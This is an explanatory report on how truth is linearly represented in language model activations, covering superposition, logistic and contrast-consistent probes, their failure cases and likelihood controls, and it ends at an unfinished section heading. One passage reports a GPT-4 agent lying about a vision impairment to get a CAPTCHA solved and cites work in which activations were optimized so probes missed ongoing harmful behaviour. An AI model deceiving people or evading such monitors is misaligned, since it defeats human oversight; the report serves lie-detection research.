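# Linear representations of truth in language models and the effects of superposition

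## Statements, activations, features and superposition

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The network makes each prediction by computing long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can record while the model runs. A simple linear classifier can often use one of these lists to identify whether a plain factual statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", is true. Researchers call the direction along which the activations for true and false statements separate a truth direction.

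A language model's activations represent many properties of a sentence besides its truth, such as its topic, its grammar and whether it contains "not". If, as many researchers suspect, these properties outnumber the dimensions of the activation space, some of their directions must overlap. This overlap is called superposition, and it means that a measurement of one property also picks up traces of others. Most experiments on truth directions used open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so their results may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

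### One sentence inside a model

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The Paris sentence gives roughly eight: The, city, of, Paris, is, in, France and the full stop. For each token the model looks up a starting vector. In LLaMA-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter open model from Meta, this vector has 5,120 coordinates. It then passes through 40 layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms each position separately. Both parts add to the vector and leave the old content in the sum:

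activation after a layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, writes this sum out layer by layer. At any depth, the vector at a position equals the token's starting vector plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added there so far. (The formula omits a rescaling step for simplicity.) The survey calls this running vector the residual stream, following *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In this report, "activation" means this vector at one layer and one token position.

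Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the activation at "Paris" cannot depend on "France" and cannot encode whether the statement is true. At "France" the claim is nearly complete, though the sentence could still continue. The full stop is the first position where the model has access to the finished statement, so it could store a summary of the sentence there.

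Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this by copying activations between two runs of a model. The first prompt contained two statements about cities, labelled TRUE and FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". The second replaced Chicago with Toronto. Marks and Tegmark copied saved activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run one at a time, and each time recorded the gap in log-probability between the answers TRUE and FALSE. In LLaMA-2-13B, three groups of positions mattered: the city name, the end of the statement (its last word and the full stop), and the end of the prompt, where the model answers. "Canada" and the full stop are the same tokens in both runs, so the effect of copying their activations had to come from information that the model had carried there from the city name. They mostly used the full stop, because activations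 at the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself, such as "China", regardless of whether the statement was true.

Earlier research on sentiment found similar behaviour. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) found that models collect information about the sentiment of a clause at commas, full stops and certain nouns. On a set of film reviews, erasing the sentiment direction everywhere reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 76%, and erasing it only at commas reduced it by 36%. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) also found that punctuation and small function words carry a surprising amount of context.

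This pattern does not always hold, however. Marks and Tegmark saw the summary in LLaMA-2-70B for statements about cities but not for statements translating Spanish words. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on short reasoning problems and then set activations to zero, either at full stops and question marks or everywhere else. The punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good answers in five of twelve layers in GPT-2, one of twenty-four in a DeepSeek model, and none in Gemma. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) reports that the first full stop in a text can behave like a start-of-text marker, with most layers adding almost nothing to it. This matters for one-sentence inputs, where the final full stop is also the first. The effect cannot be total for the statements discussed here, since Marks and Tegmark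 found true and false statements well separated at that position, but the best position to read needs to be checked for each model.

### What counts as true

"True" has a narrow meaning in this research. Marks and Tegmark restrict it to factuality, the truth or falsehood of a declarative statement such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." Several neighbouring notions fall outside:

- **Correct question answering.** "What country is Paris in? France" is a good answer to a question, but on this definition the text has no truth value.
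- **Honesty.** A lie depends on what the speaker believes and intends. Factuality belongs to the sentence, whoever produces it and why. A model that obeys the request "Answer this question incorrectly" produces a false statement without deceiving anyone.
- **Likelihood.** Text can be probable and false, or true and improbable.
- **Common belief.** People can agree on something false.

Researchers can separate truth from likelihood by choosing suitable statements, such as those in two datasets from Marks and Tegmark. *cities* fills the template "The city of [city] is in [country]." with cities of more than 500,000 people. Each city appears once with its own country and once with a wrong one. Marks and Tegmark drew the wrong countries in proportion to their frequency among the true statements, so that a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely than others to be true. *neg_cities* inserts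 "not" into the same statements, which flips every truth value. A statement's polarity is whether it is affirmative or negated.

In the *cities* dataset, the truth of a statement correlates at 0.85 with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it, so a classifier that relied on likelihood would appear to detect truth very well. In *neg_cities*, the correlation is −0.63, because the model gives France a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". The same classifier would give mostly wrong answers on this dataset.

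Common belief is harder to separate from truth. The paper uses simple, uncontroversial statements so that the models will almost certainly know the facts, and on such statements truth coincides with what educated people believe. It acknowledges that its experiments cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable", so a truth direction found with *cities* might instead represent common belief.

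### Stored linearly, read linearly

A feature is a property of the input, such as "is true" or "contains not", whose value a model may store in its activations. Researchers have struggled to define the term more strictly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining a feature as any function of the input, any property that people can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron (a coordinate). They leaned towards the last definition without committing to it. This vagueness matters little when studying truth, because researchers name the property in advance and label the statements themselves.

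Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give the cleanest account of what "linear" means for features. Let f be the activation and let zᵢ be the value of feature i for the text, say 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The features are **linearly represented** if

f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where each aᵢ is a fixed vector, the representation vector of its feature. To read a feature back with a linear probe, one picks a probe vector b, multiplies its coordinates with those of the activation, and adds up:

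readout = b·f

Feature i is **linearly readable** if some vector bᵢ makes bᵢ·f come out close to zᵢ on all the texts of interest.

These are different claims, although researchers have often treated them as one. Linear representation concerns how the activation is built up, while linear readability concerns what a weighted sum can get out of it. Putting the formula for f into the readout makes the gap visible:

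bᵢ·f = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over all other features j

The term with zᵢ is the signal, and the other terms are interference. The overlap bᵢ·aⱼ measures how strongly the probe for feature i responds to feature j.

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (0.6, 0.8). If a_cat itself is the probe for "cat", it also responds to every happy text, with strength 0.6. The vector b_cat = (1, −0.75) is a perfect probe because it gives 1 on a_cat and 0 on a_happy, but it points in a different direction from a_cat. Garg and colleagues prove that the probe and representation vectors can even be almost perpendicular if they are long enough. When all the vectors have length one and the readout is near exact, the two must line up.

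A feature can also be linearly readable without having its own representation vector. If an activation stores "mentions a cat" and "mentions a dog" separately, then b_cat + b_dog reads off how many of the two animals are mentioned, even though the model never added a vector for that count. A successful truth probe therefore shows that truth is linearly readable, but not that the model adds a truth vector or that later layers use one.

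It remains unsettled how generally linear representation holds. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that linear features best represent all concepts, from a weak one, that some concepts have linear features. They find support for the weak version and many counterexamples to the strong one. Research on truth directions needs only the weak version, provided that truth is among the concepts that have linear features. Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect models to store features linearly. A typical layer starts with a weighted sum, so a neuron can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step.

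### Three features in two dimensions

A two-dimensional space has room for two perpendicular directions, so a model could represent two features there without interference. In superposition, a model stores more features than the space has dimensions, so their vectors overlap.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest symmetrical case. Three vectors of length one lie in a plane at 120° to each other, so any two have the overlap aᵢ·aⱼ = −½. Each feature's readout uses its own representation vector, and ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, then sets negative readouts to zero.

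| Active features | Readouts for features 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the ReLU removes the interference and recovery is exact. With two, the correct features are recovered at half strength. With all three, the vectors cancel and the activation is the same as when no features are active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

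No other probe vector would make the linear readout exact. The three representation vectors sum to zero, so for any probe vector b, the products b·a₁, b·a₂ and b·a₃ also sum to zero. If a probe gives 1 on feature 1, its outputs on the other two must sum to −1, so they cannot both be 0. These features therefore have a perfectly linear representation that no linear probe can read exactly. Detecting whether a feature is active is easier than recovering its exact value. As long as one feature is active at a time, a threshold of ¼ on the readout for feature 1 always gives the right answer.

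The arrangement works well when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If each of the three is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then two or more are active together on about 3 inputs in 10,000. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so larger spaces also have much more room than a plane.

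Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that neural networks exploit this, and demonstrated it with toy models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the general idea to earlier work on word embeddings and, further back, to the mathematics of compressed sensing. The toy networks were trained to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list through a ReLU. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network trained on inputs where every feature was always active stored only the two most important, on perpendicular axes. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90% it stored all five, in a pentagon.

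The paper cautioned that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The usual evidence, that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, is weaker than it looks. Shi and colleagues note that if two features lie on perpendicular directions, rotating both by 45° makes every neuron respond to both features, even though the vectors remain perpendicular.

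### AND, OR and XOR

Many features take only two values, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Boolean functions combine such features into new ones:

| x | y | x AND y | x OR y | x XOR y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. If false is 0 and true is 1, the four combinations of inputs x and y are the corners of a square. The line x + y = 1.5 separates the one corner where AND is true from the other three, and the line x + y = 0.5 separates the one corner where OR is false. XOR is true at two diagonally opposite corners, and no straight line separates those from the other two.

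To prove this, suppose that weights u and v and a threshold t existed such that ux + vy exceeds t exactly when x XOR y is true. XOR is false at (0, 0), so t is at least 0. It is true at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so u and v each exceed t, and u + v exceeds 2t, which is at least t. But XOR is false at (1, 1), which requires u + v to be at most t. This is a contradiction, so no such weights and threshold exist. Barez and colleagues recall that in 1969 Minsky and Papert studied which functions particular networks could represent, and that their results contributed to a temporary decline of neural-network research.

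If the activation also stores x AND y along a third dimension, a linear probe can read XOR, because x + y − 2(x AND y) equals XOR for every combination of true (1) and false (0) values.

The running example contains an XOR already:

| Statement | Country matches city | Contains "not" | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The city of Paris is in Japan. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
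| The city of Paris is not in France. | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The city of Paris is not in Japan. | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In these four statements, truth is the XOR of whether the city matches the country and whether "not" is present. If a layer stored only these two features, a probe for the match would look like a perfect truth probe on *cities* but get every answer wrong on *neg_cities*. No linear probe on that layer could classify both datasets correctly. If one does succeed on both in a real model, the activation must also contain truth itself or some other nonlinear combination of the two features.

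### Why read truth from activations

Linear representations of truth are of practical interest because a model's answers can be a poor guide to what it has computed. Marks and Tegmark recall a case that OpenAI documented in 2023, in which a GPT-4 agent got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming a vision impairment, after writing in its private notes that it should not reveal that it was a robot. Models can also give wrong answers without lying. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered YES to every question about whether a conclusion was valid, which made it exactly 50% accurate. A linear classifier on its layer-18 activations, trained only on other logical structures, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that it ranked a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96% of the time. *Censored LLMs as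 a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests similar probes for detecting false statements by censored Chinese models. A reliable truth probe would let people check a model's statements instead of trusting them, but there are reasons for caution. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* also asks how much of the gap between activations and answers requires access to the activations, and *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers optimized a model's activations until probes caught none of its harmful behaviour, even though the behaviour continued.

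## Finding a truth direction with a linear probe

To find a truth direction, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false and record the activation each one produces at one layer and token. They then use standard statistical methods to fit a vector that separates the true statements from the false ones. Researchers disagree mostly about what this vector represents, because the two sets of statements can differ in many ways besides truth.

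### From labelled statements to a probe vector

The statements should be clearly true or false, in roughly equal numbers, and as little else as possible should vary with the label. Templates make these conditions easier to meet. Besides *cities*, Marks and Tegmark built *sp_en_trans*, with statements such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", and *larger_than* and *smaller_than*, which compare numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translations by hand and deleted every word with more than one good translation.

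Researchers must also choose which token and layer to probe. The token is usually the last one of the statement or the full stop after it. The best layer isn't known in advance, so researchers tend to try several. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces models' knowledge back to their training data, keeps the layer with the highest AUROC on a development set separate from the test set. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which examines how truth probes cope with altered versions of statements, tries six layers and reports the best. Choosing the layer with the best reported score slightly inflates the result. Here the inflation affects only the result for the original statements, because the study picks the layer using those and keeps it for the altered versions.

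Then the researcher centres the activations by subtracting their mean. Statements from one template share words and grammar, and subtracting the mean removes the part of the activations they have in common. Marks and Tegmark centre their data and fit probes without a constant term, so the boundary between "true" and "false" runs through the mean of the data. Centring a new dataset on its own mean removes any constant offset between, say, city statements and number statements, but it implicitly assumes that the new dataset contains both true and false statements. If all the statements were true, centring would subtract the truth component along with everything else the statements share, and the probe would classify some of them as false.

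The usual way to fit the probe vector is logistic regression. With f for the activation and b for the probe vector, as before, the probe turns its readout into a probability:

p = σ(b·f + c), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and c is the constant term, which is zero in Marks and Tegmark's probes. Let y be 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Fitting means finding the b and c that minimize the total over all training statements of

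−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A true statement that gets p = 0.9 adds about 0.11 to this total, and one that gets p = 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most. Each step of the simplest fitting procedure adds a small multiple of (y − p)f to b for every statement. This moves b towards the activations of true statements and away from those of false ones, in proportion to the probe's error on each.

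A probe's accuracy on its training statements is very weak evidence that it has found a truth direction. An activation in LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 coordinates, while the negated version of *sp_en_trans* has only 354 statements. When there are fewer statements than coordinates and no activation is a weighted sum of the others, some linear probe fits any labelling perfectly, even a random one. Marks and Tegmark therefore fit the probe on a random 80% of a dataset and measure its accuracy on the held-out 20%.

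However, a random split gives the training and test sets the same topic and template. A probe trained on *cities* could score well by detecting how strongly a city and a country are associated, a feature that statements comparing two numbers don't have. A transfer test is stricter because it tests the probe on a topic that was not in its training data.

### A supervised classifier and its transfer test

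In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) tested whether a classifier trained to separate true from false sentences transfers to a new topic. They assembled 6,084 sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they started with a table of properties and made false sentences by taking a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each topic. They used OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, two Meta models with 32 layers each.

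| Layer read | OPT-6.7b | LLaMA2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65% | 83% |
| 20 | 71% | 81% |
| 24 | 69% | 76% |
| 28 | 65% | 73% |
| 32 (last) | 64% | 71% |

These accuracies are averages over the six topics, and guessing would give 50%. Probes on the middle layers are more accurate than probes on the last layer, which is mostly devoted to predicting the next token, and accuracy varies a lot by topic. Later work repeatedly found both patterns. On LLaMA2-7b, the best layer reached 92% on cities and 69% on chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the models' training data contained more about cities.

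Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave about 54% accuracy. The same classifier also scored about 54% on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, which suggests that the wording of the sentences does not reveal their labels.

Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, not a linear probe, so its success does not show that truth is linearly readable. To test whether it could have memorized its training data, they also trained it with shuffled labels. It reached 62.5% accuracy on the training sentences, against 86.4% with the real labels, and they concluded that it lacked the capacity to overfit completely. But its first layer alone has over a million weights for about five thousand sentences, so the short training (five passes through the data) is probably the better explanation for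 the lower accuracy. Either way, the gap means that the real labels follow some pattern in the activations.

A second test used 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written and three people had fact-checked. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. The classifier labeled about 70% of the sentences true, though fewer than half were. Azaria and Mitchell then used some of these sentences to choose a new threshold. For layer 28, this moved the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.88 and raised accuracy from 64% to 71%. A classifier can therefore keep much of its ability to rank statements on new text even when its threshold is wrong for that text, which is one reason to report AUROC alongside accuracy.

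They also compared the classifier with the probability that the model assigns to a sentence. OPT-6.7b gave "Humans don't need water" about 400,000 times the probability of "H2O is water, which is essential for humans", largely because the first sentence is shorter. The classifier gave the first sentence a truth score of 0.03 and the second 0.90. However, it gave only 0.05 to "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which is true but contains a very rare word.

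### Contrast-consistent search

Supervised probes need labels from people, which is a drawback if the aim is to check a model's statements on matters that people cannot judge. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), which appeared a few months before Azaria and Mitchell's paper, proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

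The method starts from yes-or-no questions and writes each one out with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two texts is right, but the method does not know which. It records the activation at the last token of each. The most obvious difference between the two activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so Burns and colleagues subtract the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". A linear probe with the function σ then assigns each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the average over all questions of

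[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term penalizes inconsistency, so it is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would also minimize this term, so the second term penalizes pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. For example, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 for a pair with p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, but 0.25 for a pair with both probabilities at 0.5. To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checks whether the result exceeds 0.5.

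A probe that swaps true and false throughout satisfies the consistency requirement equally well, so training does not determine which side of the boundary is "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set, so their scores could not fall below 50%. They describe how conjunctions could, in principle, be used to identify the "true" side without labels.

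"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tests contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets, covering film reviews, topic classification, common-sense reasoning and other tasks. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five of the models. The sixth was excluded because it had been trained on most of the datasets. The models' own answers were 62.8% accurate, or 67.2% when adjusted to split evenly between the two options. Logistic regression trained with labels, which the paper treats as a ceiling, reached 83.7%. CCS beat the adjusted answers by almost 13 points on T5 but trailed them by two on RoBERTa.

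Burns and colleagues tested misleading prompts by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model may have computed the right answer while giving the wrong one. However, a footnote in the paper reports that a prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, which suggests that the prefix may have lowered the model's accuracy simply because it was unusual.

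CCS also transferred between tasks. Training it on Amazon product reviews and testing it on the other datasets gave an average accuracy of 71.8%, about the same as training on each dataset separately. But a simpler method that dropped the CCS loss reached 70.1%. It used the single direction along which the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations varied most. Ignoring consistency lowered accuracy by only about one point, so consistency can hardly be what singles out truth.

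### Why other features also fit the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of a question satisfies the consistency requirement perfectly, whereas Burns and colleagues had argued that few features besides truth would. Let h be any such property, for instance whether the question has an even number of letters, with h = 1 for yes and 0 for no. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a consistency term of [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. Its confidence term is the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h, which is also 0 because one of the two is always 0. The total loss is therefore 0, the lowest possible value, and the probe's answer to each question is h.

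A second theorem concerns changing any probe's answers on any set of questions by replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. This only changes the sign of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1, the quantity inside the consistency term, so its square stays the same. The original confidence term does change, since it rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetrical version that treats probabilities near 0 and 1 alike, which leaves the whole loss unchanged. So for any set of answers, some probe gives those answers with exactly the same loss as the original probe.

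Farquhar and colleagues point out that their theorems do not guarantee that a linear probe can express such a solution or that training would find it. To follow h, a linear probe must give a high readout both when h holds and the text ends in "Yes" and when h fails and the text ends in "No". This is a negated XOR of h and the answer, so the activations must already make the combination linearly readable. But truth in a contrast pair has the same form. "Are cats mammals? No" is false because the right answer and the given one differ. An activation space that lets CCS read truth may therefore well let it read other properties too.

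Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues show that this happens in practice. They worked mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and with film reviews that the probe had to sort into positive and negative. They randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. All the unsupervised methods dropped to chance on the reviews. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy, and whether a probe did so depended only on its random starting values.

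Real data rarely ends in an arbitrary word like "Banana", so the next experiment used an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and then gave a randomly chosen verdict from her. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's verdict instead of the review's sentiment. With T5-FLAN-XXL, which had further training to follow instructions, this happened only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. The probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs, because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, a feature for whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", occurs twice would give identical results.

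In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism, but never stated her view of the text in question. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes' outputs matched the answer Alice would have given, while the probes stayed accurate on other topics. Ordinary wording choices also affected accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, adding an instruction to interpret each question literally made the unsupervised probes on Chinchilla more accurate.

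These results don't imply that the model's activations lacked the right answer. Logistic regression with labels did well throughout, although Farquhar and colleagues report its accuracy on its own training data, which is weak evidence for the reason given earlier. Their plots are more convincing. In the "Banana" experiment, positive and negative reviews still formed separate groups inside the two large clusters for the inserted words. The activations still distinguished the reviews by sentiment, but another feature was more salient, meaning that the activations varied more along its direction. Farquhar and colleagues polled themselves and gave a probability of over 95% that CCS would be unlikely to help directly with alignment, and 70% for other unsupervised methods based on consistency.

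*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair the method by sorting the contrast pairs into clusters and then normalizing each cluster separately. Subtracting the "Yes" and "No" means removes only the most salient difference, and the next most salient may not be knowledge. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried cluster normalization in a limited way and still concluded that the problem persists. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to tell correct solutions of school mathematics problems from incorrect ones. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points. Most lost less than 5 points when the prompt had extra punctuation, and less than 2 when its tense changed.

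Their test on political statements showed a more serious problem, which also affects probes trained with labels. The prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but almost every method without labels for this task gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its truth. One of these methods was a supervised probe trained on the labeled number comparisons in Marks and Tegmark's *larger_than*, so training with truth labels on one topic did not prevent the probe from tracking a more salient feature on another.

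### Patching, plots and transfer in *The Geometry of Truth*

Marks and Tegmark used simpler statements, chose activations more carefully and ran many transfer tests to address these doubts about CCS and about Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which had failed on statements containing "not".

Marks and Tegmark chose which activations to use from the patching experiment with Chicago and Toronto, which they ran at every layer. Copying activations at the full stop can change the output only in a band of layers. Below the band, the model has not yet moved the relevant information to the full stop, and above it, later positions have already received what they need. Marks and Tegmark chose the last layer in this band, which is layer 15 of 40 for LLaMA-2-13B. When they applied the model's output step directly to activations at the end of the prompt, the top tokens were words like "true" and "TRUE",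 so those activations already encoded the model's answer. The activations at the full stop come earlier in the computation, before the model turns its assessment into a word.

The patching prompts had the model label statements as TRUE or FALSE, which might lead it to compute truth values it otherwise wouldn't. In all later experiments, Marks and Tegmark therefore gave the model only the statements, without examples or a question.

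They looked at the activations before fitting any probe. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of centred activations varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. For each template dataset, plotting the first two components for LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B gave two visible groups, one of true statements and one of false. PCA doesn't use the labels, so unlike a probe, it cannot pick out a faint direction among thousands just because that direction happens to fit them. However, the datasets hold the template and topic fixed, which leaves few other sources of variation. In text where subject and style vary freely, the top components would be much more likely to reflect those differences instead of truth.

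The groups appear abruptly as one moves through the layers. The first layers show nothing useful, and the separation emerges in the early-middle ones, somewhat later for statements that join two claims with "and". The plots also show whether datasets share a direction. For LLaMA-2-13B, the first component of *cities* also separates true from false statements in several other datasets, including less tidy ones that other researchers had collected. The number comparisons show a change with model size:

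- In LLaMA-2-7B, the statements group by surface features, such as whether they contain "eighty".
- In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false separate in both sets, but in opposite directions for *larger_than* and *smaller_than*.
- In LLaMA-2-70B, both sets separate along a common direction.

Marks and Tegmark take this as a sign that larger models represent more abstract properties. The directions in the middle model may be opposite because it represents some feature that correlates with truth in one set and with falsehood in the other. A probe trained on only one of the sets can rely on such a feature. Training on both sets together makes the feature useless for predicting the label, and this improved transfer to the other datasets, even though *smaller_than* resembles them no more than *larger_than* does. Training on *cities* together with its negations also improved transfer, mostly by raising accuracy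 on other negated statements.

The transfer tests used logistic regression, CCS and the difference-of-means probe, whose vector runs from the mean activation of false statements to that of true ones. Transfer was generally good for the 13B and 70B models and worse for the 7B model. In the two larger models, all three kinds of probe classified more than 95% of the Spanish translation statements correctly after training only on number comparisons. These two kinds of statement share no topic, no template and hardly any vocabulary. Greater factual knowledge in a larger model would not by itself make a vector fitted to numbers work on Spanish words, so the model must represent something that true statements of both kinds have in common.

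### Ruling out likelihood

That common factor could still be likelihood. LLaMA-2-70B tends to assign high probability to true city statements and low probability to true negated ones, and the correlation between truth and likelihood is even stronger for the Spanish translations. We can roughly estimate how well a probe would do if it read only likelihood. If likelihood were a yes-or-no property, with half of the statements on each side, a correlation of r would mean that it matched truth on a fraction (1 + r)/2 of the statements.

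| Dataset | Correlation of truth with log-probability | Approximate accuracy from likelihood alone |
|---|---|---|
| *cities* | 0.85 | 93% |
| *sp_en_trans* | 0.95 | 98% |
| *neg_cities* | −0.63 | 19% |
| *neg_sp_en_trans* | −0.89 | 6% |

Transfer from numbers to Spanish does not by itself show that the probe detects truth rather than likelihood, because a probe for likelihood would also pass that test.

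Marks and Tegmark checked this by training probes directly on likelihood. Their dataset *likely* consists of 10,000 pieces of text that LLaMA-13B generated without a prompt. Each ends with either the model's most probable next token or its hundredth most probable. The texts, which include the opening of a market report on sweaters, make no factual claims, so a probe trained to separate the two kinds can only learn how probable the last token is.

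The probes trained on *likely* did well on *sp_en_trans*, as the table suggests. On other datasets, especially those where truth and probability are negatively correlated, they did worse than chance. Random guessing would score about 50%, so a score well below that means the probe is detecting something negatively correlated with truth. Likelihood has this relationship to truth in *neg_cities*, where "The city of Paris is not in France" ends in the expected word but is false. Averaged over all the test sets, probes trained on *likely* performed poorly, while those trained on true and false statements usually transferred well in the larger models. Likelihood therefore cannot account for everything the truth probes detect.

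The control applies only to likelihood, and other properties need their own controls. High accuracy on held-out and transferred statements means that some weighted sum of the coordinates tracks truth across the tested texts. Any property that varies with truth in all of those texts would produce the same score. Researchers can exclude such properties only one at a time, by finding statements where the property does not vary with truth, as Marks and Tegmark did with negations.

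### Readable features that a network ignores

Even if a probe detects only truth, the model might never use the information it detects. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose a linear probe separates two groups of inputs with 100% accuracy at one layer, but all the weights of the next layer are zero. Everything after that point is then the same for both groups.

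In a less contrived example, they trained small networks to recognize items of clothing in randomly coloured pictures, so colour was no help with the task. A linear probe could still read the colour from the networks' activations. For truth, patching narrows the gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses, since it shows that the model's answer depends on the activation at the full stop. But patching replaces the whole activation. To test a single direction, researchers have to change the activation along that direction alone and see whether the answer changes.

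Walker and colleagues propose to tie the probe itself to what the network uses, by replacing activations with what they call centroids. A centroid describes what a part of the network does to an input, whereas the activation describes where the input lies. The centroid is the sum of the rows of that part's Jacobian at the input, a matrix with one row per output that gives the rate at which the output changes with each input coordinate. For example, a layer might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two outputs, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At the input (2, 1), both outputs are positive, the rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the centroid is (2, 0). At (1, 2), ReLU sets the second output to zero, so its row is (0, 0) and the centroid is (1, 1). Inputs that the layer transforms in the same way have the same centroid, even if their activations are far apart. In the clothing experiment, probes on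 centroids could read colour only to the extent that it mattered for the task.

For language models, Walker and colleagues trained difference-of-means probes on *likely*, one of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, using the MLP part of layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B. They then tested the probes on true and false statements from Marks and Tegmark's other datasets. Probes on centroids transferred better than probes on activations. They conclude that centroids capture the action of producing a truthful statement, which seems a lot to infer from training on *likely*, since it contains no truth labels and Marks and Tegmark had included it as a control. A probe trained on likelihood that classifies truth accurately may have found a feature that likely and true texts share. Testing it on the negated datasets, where likelihood and truth diverge, would help check this.

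## How a truth direction forms during training

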